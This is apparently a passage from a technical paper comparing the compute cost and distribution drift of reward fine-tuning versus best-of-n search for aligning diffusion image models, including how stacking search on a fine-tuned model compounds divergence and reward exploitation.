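| DRaFT, one run on Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 1.7 GPU-hours | 1 |
| DRaFT, a sweep of eight KL weights | 256 GPU-hours | 1 |
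| Universal guidance | nothing | about 30 |
| Best-of-50 | nothing | about 50 |
| DOODL, 20 updates | nothing | about 60 |
| DNO, 50 iterations | nothing | more than 100 |

Best-of-50 adds about 1.6 minutes per image on Stable Diffusion 1.5. The added time equals that of one DRaFT run after about 60 images, and that of the sweep after about 10,000. A service that makes millions of images for a fixed reward has a strong reason to fine-tune. Search suits someone who needs a few images or changes the reward often.

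Xie and colleagues point out that developers must repeat fine-tuning for each new base model and each new reward. AlignGraft reduces this work by training only a small model. Each denoising step then needs two extra predictions from the small model. If compute is proportional to parameter count, these would add about 60% to the compute per step when a 2.5-billion-parameter model guides an 8-billion-parameter model.

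The growing compute requirement also limits search. Going from 16 to 64 candidates quadruples the compute and adds only 0.58 standard deviations in the normal example. Matching DRaFT's estimated distance with 100,000 candidates would take about 55 GPU-hours for a single image. Few users would run a search that long, so they tend to stop best-of-n early even if they haven't thought about hacking. In fine-tuning, a longer run or a higher learning rate can cover the same distance with little extra compute.

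### Search on top of a fine-tuned model

When a developer runs best-of-n on a fine-tuned model, the total divergence from the original base model is

log n − (n − 1)/n + E[ log p_tuned(x) − log p_base(x) ],

where the average runs over the images that the search selects. The second term is not simply the fine-tuned model's own divergence. If training and search use the same reward, search selects the images that training had already made more likely, so the term grows.

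In the normal example, suppose that fine-tuning reaches the exact tilt at 1.84 nats, and best-of-16 then selects for the same reward. Best-of-16 alone would also move the distribution 1.84 nats, but the two steps together move it 7.1 nats, nearly twice the sum, and raise the average reward by 3.7 standard deviations. If the search used a score unrelated to the training reward, the total would be 3.7 nats.

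Using a second reward for the search keeps the outputs closer to the base model and may let the search reject exploits that training introduced. It can reject them only if the two reward models make different errors, but PickScore and HPSv2 may not.

Lee and colleagues' results show that combining search with fine-tuning need not be harmful. When they searched for the same aesthetic reward they had trained the model on, the ImageReward score stayed level for DAV-KL but fell from 0.95 to 0.91 for DAV, which was trained without a KL penalty. The drop is small, but it is in the direction one would expect when search starts from a model that has already moved further from the pretrained model.
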